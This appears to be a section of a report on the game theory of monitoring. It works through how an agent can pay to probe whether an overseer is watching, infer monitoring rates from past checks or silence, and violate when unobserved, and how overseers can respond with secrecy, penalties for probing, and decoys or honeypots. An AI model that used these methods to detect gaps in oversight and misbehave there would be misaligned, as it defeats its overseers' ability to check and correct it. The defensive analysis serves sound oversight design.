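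An agent that has to infer the rate from experience is in between. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who see only a finite number of the leader's past moves, and finds that the commitment that would be ideal with perfect observation can be far from ideal here. The inspection game has the same problem, because an overseer that checks at exactly the threshold rate relies on the agent to know that rate precisely. An agent that watches 20 occasions at a true rate of 10% will see at most one check about 39% of the time. If it takes that frequency at face value, it concludes that the rate is 5% or lower and violates. Doubling the rate to 20% reduces the chance of seeing at most one check to about 7%.

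### Why a small observation cost can destroy commitment

The private-rate example applies a result that economists first worked out for competing firms. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which a leader chooses normal or high output and a follower chooses normal or low output. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

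| | Follower: normal | Follower: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: normal** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader: high** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If they choose simultaneously, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does, and both earn 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader picks high output, the follower cuts back, and the leader earns 7, where the extra 1 is the value of commitment. The leader gains because the follower sees an action that the leader has actually taken.

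Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that this advantage disappears if the follower's observation contains even slight noise. A follower that is certain the leader will choose high output will attribute a signal of normal output to error and still cut back. The leader can therefore switch to normal output and earn 10, so high output is not stable. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that of the simultaneous game, in which each side earns 6.

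The argument works just as well if the observation is accurate but costs money. In Várdy (2004), *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, the follower can pay a fee to see the leader's action exactly. When the leader's choice is predictable, the follower won't pay for confirmation of what it already knows. The leader's choice then can't influence the follower, and commitment is worthless however small the fee. (In a laboratory test, Morgan and Várdy found that commitment survived low observation costs but not high ones.)

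Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, extended the result to contests in which two rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as lobbying for a law. In their model, commitment loses its value in every equilibrium, even when players can randomise. Effort is continuous, and for any given behaviour by the second player, the first has a single best level of effort. The first player therefore never randomises, and its choice is predictable. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found the same for many standard games, including price competition between firms. With a small observation cost, payoffs are the same as when the first player's action is unobservable.

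These results do not show that random checks are safe when looking is costly. In these models, the follower has no use for a look because it can predict the leader's action. It cannot predict the action of an overseer that monitors at random, so even an agent that knows the monitoring rate would find it worth paying to see whether it is being monitored this time. The fragility results apply to the overseer's promise of a rate, which the agent may find too costly to verify.

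### What revives it

A leader can preserve its advantage by being slightly unpredictable. In the two-firm example with a fee of 0.1, suppose the leader chooses high output 95% of the time and normal output 5% of the time, while the follower pays to look 75% of the time and cuts back whenever it doesn't look. Looking lets the follower earn 6 instead of 4 in the 5% of cases where the leader chooses normal output, so it is worth exactly the 0.1 fee. The leader earns 7 from high output and an average of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 from normal output. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, and the leader keeps the full value of commitment.

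Várdy found that an equilibrium like this exists whenever the fee is low enough. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) proves that when observation is slightly noisy, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) allows for more players and shows that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game still holds approximately under noisy observation.

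Theorists disagree about whether players would reach the mixed equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also cite Oechssler and Schlag, who found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the simultaneous outcome instead.

Other models that restore the value of moving first also give the follower something to learn. In Maggi (1999), *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, the leader knows something about its own situation that the follower doesn't, such as its costs. This makes the leader hard to predict even if it never randomises, so its action is worth observing. Morgan and Várdy get a similar effect in tournaments, where the follower pays to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. A long jumper's effort may be predictable,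 but the distance jumped also depends on luck, so the second jumper still wants to know it. If the cost of observing is low enough, the first jumper keeps the full value of moving first.

Finer signals can also help the leader. In Morgan and Várdy's contests, the follower either pays for a perfect view or sees nothing. Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower buy any degree of precision, at a cost that rises without limit as the signal approaches perfection. When the leader is the favourite, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises and earns more than it would if the follower saw everything for free. However, I wouldn't credit this result to precision alone.

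The leader in this model can let a trusted third party randomise on its behalf, which gives it some of the commitment that Morgan and Várdy's leader lacks. An overseer could do something similar by letting an outside body choose at random when to monitor.

Morgan and Várdy (2013) report that commitment also regains its value when bounded rationality is modeled with quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. This is probably because a leader who can make mistakes is worth observing.

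Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer draw these results together. When the follower can choose whether to observe or use the information, the leader's commitment has value only if the information has value to the follower. They argue that this condition nearly always holds in practice, because nobody is completely certain what another person will do.

This is persuasive for monitoring rates. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the overseer monitors 12% of occasions and a 10% chance that it never monitors. The average rate is 10.8%, so an agent that doesn't know which is true complies. Finding out that the overseer never monitors would be worth 10, so looking at the rate is worth 1 on average. The agent would pay a fee of 0.1 to look, and an overseer that expected this would have a reason to keep its promise. A little doubt about the overseer's diligence can therefore make a diligent overseer's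 promise more credible, but too much doubt would make the agent violate without looking.

### Buying information about an opponent's choice

*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) models the purchase of information more directly. Two players choose their strategies before play begins, and one can buy a noisy signal about the strategy the other has chosen, which may be a plan for responding to later moves. The spy does not learn the probabilities with which the opponent chose that strategy.

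For games with two options on each side, they find that the price determines only whether the spy buys information, not how much. In the inspection game, for example, the agent probes on 5% of occasions whether a look costs 2 or 8, because that rate keeps the overseer indifferent and depends only on the overseer's costs. The price instead affects the overseer's monitoring rate, which is 80% when a look costs 2 and 20% when it costs 8.

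They also find that the spy acts as though its information were certain, even though it is sometimes wrong. This makes sense because the spy would have no reason to pay for information that didn't affect its actions.

Their third result concerns the chain-store game, in which an established firm wants to scare off a newcomer by threatening a price war. The threat is empty if the newcomer can't see whether the firm has decided to fight. Espionage occurs in equilibrium exactly when the firm would do better by committing first than it does in the ordinary equilibrium. In an earlier version, Solan and Yariv (1998), *Games with Espionage*, sufficiently cheap spying leads some established firms to fight and others to give way, and this variation makes spying worth paying for.

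A player who is being spied on can benefit from it. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, describes two opposing effects in Solan and Yariv's model: the spy gains knowledge, but the other player, who knows about the spying, gains something like a first-mover advantage. Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014), in *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, study a monopolist that can expand its capacity to deter a newcomer. If both sides know how accurate the newcomer's spying is, the monopolist benefits from it, and benefits more as accuracy increases. A newcomer whose spying is fairly accurate ends up worse off.

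An overseer can benefit in the same way if its checks neither stop the harm nor earn it anything. Against an agent that can't look, such an overseer has no reason to check, so it never does, the agent always violates, and the overseer loses 40 each time. If the agent can pay 2 to look, there is also an equilibrium in which the overseer monitors 80% of the time, the agent looks on 5% of occasions, and the overseer loses only 2 on average. The overseer now has a reason to check, because the agent might see the check and hold back. But the equilibrium with no monitoring also survives, as in Várdy's problem, because an agent that is sure nobody is checking doesn't look, and so wouldn't notice if the overseer started.

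The closest published model to a paid probe is in Young and Belmonte (2020), *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*. The buyer pays an "oracle" that either correctly reveals the opponent's realised action or gives no answer. Paying more makes an answer more likely. As in the three-option game, the buyer learns the action drawn from a mixed strategy.

They prove that, at an interior equilibrium, the buyer purchases information until a little more would be worth exactly what it costs. Setting the value of a look equal to its cost, k, gives both monitoring rates derived above. For an agent that would otherwise comply, a look is worth (1 − p)g, so the rate is 80%. For one that would otherwise violate without looking, a look is worth the expected penalty it avoids, pL, so the rate is 2.2%.

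Young and Belmonte also explain why the two overseers move in opposite directions. As information gets cheaper, the opponent at some points shifts from risky actions towards ones that lose little if the buyer sees them. The safe action for an overseer that wants to prevent harm is to monitor, which loses 2 whatever the agent does, while an overseer that wants only catches is safe staying away, which loses nothing.

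Unlike Solan and Yariv, they find that the buyer may buy gradually more information as the price falls. The results differ because their oracle is never wrong and its price schedule can take many shapes. When every look has the same price, as in the inspection game, lowering that price changes the opponent's behavior but not the amount of information bought.

Cheap information can also hurt the buyer. In one of Young and Belmonte's games, the opponent can refuse to play, which gives both sides zero. Without an oracle, the buyer earns 2 on average and the opponent earns 0.5. As information becomes cheaper, the buyer's payoff first rises, to about 2.3 under one of their price schedules, then falls towards zero as the opponent refuses increasingly often. The buyer would like to promise not to look, but has no way to make the promise binding.

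An overseer often has the same option, since it can decline to employ the agent. Suppose the overseer can commit to a monitoring rate, and employing the agent is worth 1 to it per occasion. If the agent can't look, securing full compliance costs the overseer 0.2, so it employs the agent. If the agent can pay 2 to look, securing full compliance costs 1.6, so the overseer doesn't employ the agent, even if it would have complied every time.

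## Theory: how closely to look and when to stop

In the three-option game, the agent can buy one look of fixed quality or none. Most agents have more choice. A driver can glance at the roadside or stop and search it for cameras, and a firm can make one phone call about the inspectors' plans or twenty. These agents must decide how much to learn and which mistakes they can tolerate.

The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of this choice called rational inattention. The agent can design any signal it likes, and it pays in proportion to the uncertainty that the signal removes. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which at a monitoring rate p equals

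H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest, about 0.69, when monitoring is as likely as not. The agent pays λ for each unit of entropy it removes. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) explains that this cost is roughly what an agent would pay if it learned by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. At λ = 20, a question with two equally likely answers costs about 14.

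### How often a partly informed agent violates

Matějka and McKay derive a general rule for choices under this cost. In each situation, the probability of an action is proportional to its overall frequency multiplied by e^(payoff/λ). The monitoring results below are this report's own calculations from that rule.

Write v for the share of all occasions on which the agent violates. On unmonitored occasions, where violating pays g, the agent violates with probability

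v e^(g/λ) / (v e^(g/λ) + 1 − v).

On monitored occasions, −L replaces g. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by 1 − p and p, has to equal v. Always complying and always violating both satisfy this condition trivially, and the only other solution is

v = (1 − p)/(1 − e^(−L/λ)) − p/(e^(g/λ) − 1).

If the formula gives a number below 0, the agent always complies, and if it gives a number above 1, the agent always violates. In both cases it buys no information.

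Take the usual gain of 10 and penalty of 90, with λ = 20 and a monitoring rate of 30%. The agent violates on about 25% of all occasions: 35% of the unmonitored ones and 0.4% of the monitored ones. An overseer that made 300 checks would expect to find one violation. Full compliance requires v to be zero, which happens once

p ≥ (e^(g/λ) − 1) / (e^(g/λ) − e^(−L/λ)),

or about 40%. The table repeats the calculation for other prices of information.

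| λ | Required monitoring, L = 90 | Required monitoring, unlimited penalty | Violations when unmonitored, p = 30% | Violations when monitored, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 86% | 93% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 63% | 63% | 75% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 40% | 39% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 21% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The option to buy a rough answer can lead an agent to commit violations when it would otherwise comply. At λ = 20 and a 30% monitoring rate, removing all the uncertainty would cost 12.2 but be worth only 7. An agent that could buy only complete answers would therefore comply, as it would at any monitoring rate above about 15%. An agent that can buy a rough answer spends 1.9 on one and earns 2.3 from the violations it then commits.

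With a fixed probe, the agent stopped looking once each look cost 9. Here, however high the price of information λ, there is a range of monitoring rates just above 10% at which the agent still learns something and sometimes violates. At λ = 1,000 that range ends at about 10.5%, so in practice the overseer could ignore it.

After looking, the agent holds one of two beliefs. At λ = 20, it either puts the chance of monitoring at 0.4% and violates, or puts it at 40% and complies. These beliefs are the same for every actual monitoring rate between 0.4% and 40%. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% cuts violations from 76% of occasions to 25%, but whenever the agent violates, it still puts the chance of monitoring at 0.4%.

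### Why even an unlimited penalty leaves a floor

Heavy penalties restored deterrence when the agent's probe sometimes missed monitoring, but only because the agent could not change the probe. An agent that chooses its own signal responds to a heavier penalty by choosing one with fewer misses and more false alarms.

At λ = 20 and a 30% monitoring rate, raising the penalty from 90 to 990 cuts violations on monitored occasions to almost zero, but violations on unmonitored occasions fall only from 35% to 34%. As with a perfect probe, the heavier penalty mostly reduces the violations that the overseer records.

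If the penalty is unlimited, the agent can violate only when it is certain that nobody is monitoring. Suppose it buys a signal that very occasionally proves this and otherwise tells it almost nothing. Under the entropy cost, each such proof costs λ ln(1/(1 − p)), and it lets the agent earn g. The signal is worth buying whenever g is larger, so the required monitoring rate can never fall below

1 − e^(−g/λ).

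With g = 10 and λ = 20, this floor is 39%. A proof costs 7.1 at a 30% monitoring rate, which is less than the gain of 10, and 10.2 at a 40% rate.

The floor exists because the entropy cost assumes that an agent can become certain it is unmonitored at a finite cost. That may not always be possible, since a camera may be hidden too well for any feasible search to rule it out. If the cost of ruling out monitoring rose without limit as the agent approached certainty, a large enough penalty would deter at any monitoring rate above zero. An overseer that relies on heavy penalties therefore needs to keep the agent from finding conclusive evidence that it is unmonitored, while the number of weak clues it can find matters much less.

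Higher stakes also favour the agent. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying every payoff by a constant affects behaviour in the same way as dividing λ by that constant. If the gain increases to 100 and the penalty to 900, the required monitoring rate at λ = 20 rises from 40% to 99%, although the ratio of gain to penalty is unchanged.

### Rewards that make looking worthwhile

Matějka and McKay prove that giving someone an extra option can make them more likely to choose an option they already had, which has an awkward implication for overseers. In their example, a decision maker with a safe action and a risky one learns nothing and plays safe. Adding a third action makes information about the situation valuable, and the better-informed decision maker sometimes takes the risky action too.

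Suppose the overseer monitors half of all occasions. At λ = 20 the agent complies every time without looking. The overseer then introduces a bonus for conspicuous good work. The extra work gains the agent 10 if the overseer is present and loses it 10 in wasted effort if not, so its average value is zero to an agent that doesn't look. But the agent now has a reason to find out whether it is being monitored. By the same formula, it violates on 42% of unmonitored occasions and 0.2% of monitored ones, and does the conspicuous work on all the others. A bonus that was the same whether or not the overseer was present would not have had this effect.

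### What the agent expects to find

What the agent chooses to learn also depends on what it thinks the overseer might do. Like Várdy's follower, the players in Denti (2021), *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, never check for something they are sure won't happen. An agent that is certain the overseer uses only cameras won't look for undercover officers. The first undercover officers will catch it, but once the overseer uses them regularly, the agent has reason to look for them too.

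The same reasoning limits threats. Denti illustrates this with a standard puzzle in which Ann, who is either tough or weak, chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and Bob wants to fight her only if she is weak. Tough Ann prefers beer and weak Ann prefers quiche. If Bob sees her breakfast for free, then in one equilibrium both types eat quiche because he threatens to fight anyone who drinks beer. If he has to pay to see it, this equilibrium disappears, because he wouldn't look and so couldn't carry out the threat. Tough Ann therefore always drinks beer. When the cost of looking is low enough, weak Ann sometimes eats quiche and sometimes pretends to be tough, and this uncertainty gives Bob a reason to look.

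An overseer that can't commit in advance keeps monitoring for a similar reason. The overseer that wants to prevent harm still checks at random only if the agent violates on 5% of unmonitored occasions. A flexible agent with λ = 20 violates that often when the monitoring rate is about 38%, so violations occur on about 3% of all occasions. Both figures lie between those for an agent that can't look (10% monitoring and 5% violations) and those for an agent that can buy a perfect look for 2 (80% and 1%).

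Denti's paper doesn't use the entropy cost, which has a drawback in games: it depends on what the agent believes beforehand, and those beliefs depend on the equilibrium. Denti notes that this can produce unappealing equilibria, a problem that Doron Ravid identified. An agent that is already sure nobody is monitoring has no uncertainty to remove, so under the entropy formula a look costs nothing. The closer the agent is to certainty, the less a perfect look costs. At λ = 20, it costs 12.2 when the overseer monitors 30% of occasions but only 1.1 when it monitors 1%. This makes sense for an agent that can tailor its questions to what it already suspects, but much less for one that has to walk round a building looking for cameras, which takes as long whatever the agent believes. For physical searches like this, the fixed price k is probably the better model.

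Denti (2023), in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, observes that players in a game have reason to learn what the other players know, as well as to learn about the world. If inspectors can't pursue every firm that breaks the rules, each firm is safer violating when the others do, and it may find it more useful to watch its competitors than the inspector.

Denti extends Matějka and McKay's rule to a class of games, including some coordination problems, in which players can study each other's information. As information becomes easier to acquire, the players settle on a single outcome. If they can learn only about the world, many outcomes remain possible. An overseer of several agents that communicate should therefore be wary of treating their violations as independent.

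### Watching before acting

So far in this section, the agent has known the monitoring rate and has paid to learn whether it is being monitored on a single occasion. An agent that doesn't know the rate can watch for a while before it acts, but it has to decide when to stop watching.

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) uses Los Angeles International Airport as an example. Police place checkpoints on the roads into the airport according to a randomised schedule. An attacker can drive round the entrances on several days, estimate how often the police cover each one, and pick a target. The paper assumes that an attack takes too much preparation for the attacker to see today's checkpoints and strike at once. Watching therefore reveals the monitoring policy, but not which roads will have checkpoints on the day of the attack.

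In this first model, the attacker makes a fixed number of observations. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) instead lets the attacker decide after each observation whether to attack or pay a fixed cost to observe again. This cost includes the risk that guards notice the attacker watching. The attacker starts with a rough belief about the guards' schedule and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each stage, it compares the value of the best attack available now with the value of continuing, given that it will face the same choice after the next observation.

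The paper proves that the attacker always stops observing eventually, because each new observation costs the same but after many of them one more barely changes the attacker's belief. If the attacker starts out believing all the possible schedules are equally likely, it stops after at most about M/s − N observations, where M is the largest difference in payoff between a successful and a failed attack, s is the cost of an observation and N is the number of schedules. With M = 20, s = 0.4 and five schedules, the limit is about 45 observations.

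Planning ahead matters because early observations can be worthless by themselves. Suppose an agent in the inspection game thinks every monitoring rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After observing n occasions in a row without monitoring, it expects a rate of 1/(n + 2). This falls below 10%, the threshold for violating to be worthwhile, only after nine such observations. No single observation would change the agent's initial decision, so an agent that valued each one separately would never start observing.

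If the agent expects 100 later opportunities, however, it can plan to watch until it sees a check or has watched nine occasions without one. It estimates a one-in-ten chance of reaching nine, after which the later violations would be worth about 91 in total. The plan takes 2.8 observations on average, so it is worth following at any price below about 3.2 per observation.

An and colleagues tested the 2013 model on randomly generated games with five targets and one guard. A defender that planned for the attacker's stopping decision did best, followed by one that assumed a fixed number of observations, then one that assumed the attacker knew the schedule perfectly. When the attacker faced a large penalty for observing, the best schedule protected the most valuable target noticeably more than it would have against a fully informed attacker. This difference shrank as the penalty fell.

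The defender has to guess the attacker's observation cost. When it guessed too high, it underestimated how much the attacker had seen, which hurt it most when the true cost was low. It still did better than the two simpler approaches. The experiments covered only overestimates, because lower guesses took too long to compute.

More watching by the attacker can even help the defender. In an example from the 2012 paper, one guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker that watches once assumes the guard favours whichever target it saw protected, so it attacks the other. The defender's best strategy is then to split its time almost equally, for an expected loss of 0.497.

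An attacker that watches twice may see each target protected once, in which case it attacks the slightly more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which cuts the loss to 0.469. The paper warns that such tactics could backfire if the defender misjudges how long the attacker watches. An attacker that knew the exact 61% figure would attack the other target and inflict an expected loss of 0.60.

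Drivers face a similar learning problem, for instance in Rajasthan, where they had to work out where police would set up checkpoints.

### Learning from past detections

An agent that can see past checks and their results may be able to predict the next check, especially if the overseer uses the same data to decide where to look. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study this in a model where the level of risk changes without anyone seeing it, as when a tax loophole opens and later closes. Agents have opportunities to violate only while risk is high, so each detection proves to the overseer that risk is currently high. When a check finds nothing, the overseer thinks high risk is less likely.

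The overseer can't commit to a monitoring rate, and at first the agents don't see its data. A short-sighted overseer checks only when the harm it expects today justifies the cost. Such an overseer does no better by using data than by ignoring the data. Data would save it money by showing when not to check, but the overseer learns only by checking, and it stops checking at exactly the point where checking and not checking cost the same.

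A forward-looking overseer checks more than this because it also values what it will learn. The agents know it checks more, so they violate less. The overseer's interest in learning therefore substitutes for a commitment to monitor. A heavier penalty can also reduce violations when the overseer is forward-looking, whereas with a short-sighted overseer it only reduces monitoring, as in the basic inspection game.

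All of this depends on the agents not seeing the detection history. Che and colleagues also consider "data-aware" agents, who see the same record as the overseer, can work out how worried it is, and violate more when it is less worried. Suppose the overseer loses 1.5 per unit of time spent checking and 1 for each undetected violation, and opportunities to violate arrive at a rate of four per unit of time while risk is high. The agents then take 75% of their opportunities when the overseer thinks high risk is as likely as not, and 37.5% just after a detection, when the overseer is certain that risk is high. These rates keep the overseer indifferent about checking whenever it puts the chance of high risk above 37.5%. It therefore gains nothing from exploring, and its expected loss is the same as if it had ignored the data.

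In the model, agents either see the history for free or don't see it at all, but the model suggests why they might pay for it. If the other agents can't see the history, one agent that gets it can wait until there has been a long stretch without detections. The overseer is then monitoring at its lowest rate, which is too low to deter a violation.

### Learning from silence

Past checks can also reveal how many checks the overseer can make. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has adequate resources. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, while a constrained one audits at a fixed rate, lower than at either effort level. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained. After enough such periods, a strategic firm breaks the rules even though a functioning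 inspector would be making high effort.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose a functioning inspector at full effort audits 30% of the time, a constrained one audits 5% of the time, and the firm initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its inspector is constrained. The firm then expects an audit with probability 25%, which is above the 10% threshold. Each period without an audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After ten such periods in a row, the firm puts the chance of a constrained inspector at 84% and expects an audit with probability 9%. This is below the threshold, so the firm violates if it cares only about the current period. A functioning inspector would go the first ten periods without an audit about 3% of the time.

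A clean audit, one that finds no violation, undoes much of this. In the same example, it divides the odds by six, which cancels almost six missed audits. It also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which can weaken the inspector's reason to make an effort later. Lukyanov's firm can learn this way only because it sees every audit. If it saw only the violations that audits uncover, it couldn't tell a clean audit from no audit.

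Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough silence leads to violation in every equilibrium. One condition is that the inspector isn't already too confident that the firm is honest. The theorem doesn't imply that such a silence will occur, and the length needed to guarantee violation can be enormous if the firm and inspector care a lot about the future. The theorem therefore supports the claim that silence can erode deterrence, but is less useful for estimating how quickly this happens.

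### When to keep the audit history secret

An overseer benefits from keeping past audits secret if they predict where it will look next. Suppose it monitors 30% of occasions in the weeks after it finds a violation somewhere, which make up 40% of all weeks, and 5% in the rest. The average rate is 15%, so an agent that knows only the average complies. An agent that sees the findings knows which weeks have the 5% rate and violates in them, gaining 5 on average from each occasion. It would pay up to 3 per occasion, averaged over all weeks, for access to the record. The overseer could publish its average rate without revealing which weeks have the lower rate, and it could release old findings once they no longer affect where it looks.

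If the overseer monitors at the same rate whatever it finds, its history contains no such pattern, and publishing it can help. Agents that underestimate the rate would see that the overseer does carry out checks. A functioning inspector like Lukyanov's could also end a damaging silence by reporting clean audits elsewhere, provided those audits reflect the same capacity. A constrained inspector would rather keep its record secret, because any gaps would show how little it can do. But if well-resourced inspectors routinely publish their audit counts, agents will probably take a refusal to publish as a sign of weakness.

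## Theory: probing as evidence against the agent, and traps for agents that probe

In the calculations so far, nobody punished the agent for looking. Suppose the overseer notices a probe with probability q and then imposes a penalty M, whether or not it is monitoring that occasion for violations. A look now costs the agent k + qM on average instead of k. (The worked numbers below are again original calculations, except where they come from a named source.)

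With the usual gain of 10, a perfect probe that costs 2 and a monitoring rate of 30%, probing is worth 7 − 2 − qM to the agent, where q is the chance that the overseer notices the probe and M is the penalty. The agent therefore gains nothing from probing once qM reaches 5, which requires a penalty of 50 if the overseer notices one probe in ten. If qM reaches 7, a probe costs 9 in total, and the agent has no reason to probe at any monitoring rate. The overseer can then go back to monitoring 10% of occasions, as in the basic game.

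Becker's approach of checking rarely and penalizing heavily works again here, because even an agent with a perfectly accurate probe risks the penalty for probing each time it uses the probe.

The penalty has to be larger if the overseer can notice probes only while it is monitoring. At a 30% monitoring rate, the required penalty rises from 50 to about 167. Reusable probes are even harder to deter. A tool that costs 200 and works on 1,000 occasions earns the agent 7,000 at that rate, so an overseer with a 10% chance of noticing it would need a penalty of 68,000.

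Work on physical security also considers the risk of watching a target. An and colleagues note that attackers may observe less often because guards could detect them. In *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* (Zhang and Luo, 2014), the attacker chooses which targets to watch based on each target's value and the risk of watching it. The attacker tends to avoid watching the riskiest target, and for the targets it skips, it learns only their total protection. A defender that plans for this does significantly better than one that assumes the attacker has watched every target, though the advantage shrinks as the attacker watches more of them.

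### What a noticed probe proves

Honest agents probe too. An engineer reads configuration files to find a fault, and a new employee asks colleagues how the auditors work. Suppose 1% of agents intend to violate, and that 60% of them probe, while 10% of honest agents probe in their ordinary work. Suppose the overseer also builds a trap, a resource that nobody needs for ordinary work, and that 60% of intending violators touch it but only 0.1% of honest agents do. The table applies Bayes' rule to 10,000 agents under these assumptions.

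| | Ordinary probe | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Intending violators flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Honest agents flagged | 990 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged agent intends to violate | 6% | 86% |

The percentages stay the same if the overseer misses some probes, as long as it misses the same share from each group.

These probabilities depend most on how often honest agents probe or touch the trap. If every agent that intended to violate probed, the chance that a probing agent had bad intent would rise only from 6% to 9%. If only one in ten of them touched the trap, an agent that touched it would still have a 50% chance of bad intent. Not probing is weak evidence of good intent, since it lowers the chance that an agent intends to violate only from 1% to about 0.4%.

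*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that watches for break-ins. Its example is a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the software flagged every intrusive record and only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and the security officer would stop caring about them. Axelsson advises designers to leave out any rule that harmless activity has even a remote chance of triggering.

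An overseer could wait for a second probe before acting. If honest agents probe only by accident, and each accident is independent, two probes in a row raise the chance of bad intent from 6% to 27%. But if some honest agents probe because their jobs require it, they will probe again, so a second probe adds little evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

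The evidence also gets weaker when deterrence works. Suppose a penalty persuades nine-tenths of the intending violators who would have probed not to, while honest agents probe as often as before. The chance that an agent has bad intent is then 0.6% if it makes an ordinary probe and 38% if it touches the trap. An overseer that punishes only when it is fairly sure would stop punishing, and the probing would resume. To keep deterring probes, the overseer has to commit to punishing even on this weaker evidence.

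### What makes a good trap

Computer security has the most developed theory of traps, because defenders have long used honeypots, decoy systems that hold nothing of value and record everything an intruder does. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) explain in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* that every user of an internet-connected honeypot except the administrator is unauthorised by definition. A decoy inside a workplace is less clear-cut, because honest employees might well open a file called "audit schedule" out of curiosity. The overseer should measure how often they do before relying on the decoy. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the overseer would need to observe about 3,000 occasions on which honest employees could have opened the file and none did.

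A trap also has to look like the real thing, which takes continuing work. A defender can send traffic to a decoy, simulate mouse movements and put icons on its desktop, but *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) points out that an attacker may notice that all the traffic comes from one automated source and so identify the decoy. Timing can also expose a decoy. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) describes a test that repeats certain processor instructions, which take longer on a virtual machine than on a physical one. Since a honeypot may be a virtual machine, enough repetitions can expose it even over a noisy internet connection.

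Finally, the agent shouldn't learn anything from touching the trap. An agent that immediately gets a warning or a penalty learns where the trap is, and it can tell others. The overseer can delay its response or move the trap. In *An Attacker-Defender Game for Honeynets* (2009), the attacker tries to find a block of monitored internet addresses with as few probes as possible, while the defender decides how long to leave the block in place before moving it.

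Sometimes a trap can't avoid giving feedback. Rowe and colleagues note that attackers can test whether a machine is a honeypot, or decoy, by seeing how many attacks they can launch from it, because defenders normally stop honeypots from attacking anyone else. *a game theoretic investigation for high interaction honeypots* studies this problem for decoys that have joined a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The decoy has to answer the botmaster's tests well enough to stay in the network, but its owner wants to avoid liability for what it does.

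### How many decoys to place

A network with decoys resembles the inspection game. Each machine corresponds to an occasion, the share of decoys to the monitoring rate, and testing a machine before attacking it to a probe. Pawlick and Zhu use payoffs from Carroll and Grosu's earlier *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, in which the defender can disguise decoys as real systems or real systems as decoys. The attacker gains 15 from attacking a real system and loses 22 from attacking a decoy. If it can't tell them apart, it withdraws once the share of decoys exceeds the familiar threshold g/(g + L), which here is 15/(15 + 22), or about 41%.

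The defender in this example gains 1 from each real system that survives and 5 from each attack on a decoy, and it loses 10 from each compromised system. Its average payoff is about −4 just below the threshold, where the attacker attacks everything, and about 0.6 just above it, where the attacker attacks nothing. Further decoys are wasted on a purely selfish attacker. But Pawlick and Zhu warn that attacking loses the attacker very little near the threshold, so a malicious one might accept that loss to do a lot of damage. A defender that fears this should place more decoys than the formula requires.

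Pawlick and Zhu then give the attacker a free test that detects a disguise 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 50% of the time. To simplify their model, suppose the defender presents every machine as real. By the earlier formula for an imperfect probe, the share of decoys needed to deter all attacks then rises from 41% to 63%. It reaches 83% with a better test (90% detection, 30% false alarms), and no share is enough if the free test is perfect.

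An attacker's poor test can nevertheless help the defender. Pawlick and Zhu find this when real systems make up roughly 60–70% of the network. At 65%, an attacker without a test attacks everything, and the defender's average payoff is −4.75. In the simplified version, an attacker with the weaker test attacks only half of the real systems and a fifth of the decoys, and the defender's average improves to about −2.6. The attacker's average also rises, from about 2 to 3.3. Both sides gain because false alarms keep the attacker away from some real systems while the test steers it away from most decoys. When decoys make up half of the network, they are enough to deter an attacker that can't test, so the same test hurts the defender.

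Decoys also need to be plausibly attractive. Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, give the example of a network with two servers, worth 4 and 3 to an attacker, and one honeypot. If the defender makes the honeypot look worth 5, a naive attacker attacks it, but a more sophisticated one may decide it is too good to be true and attack the server worth 4.

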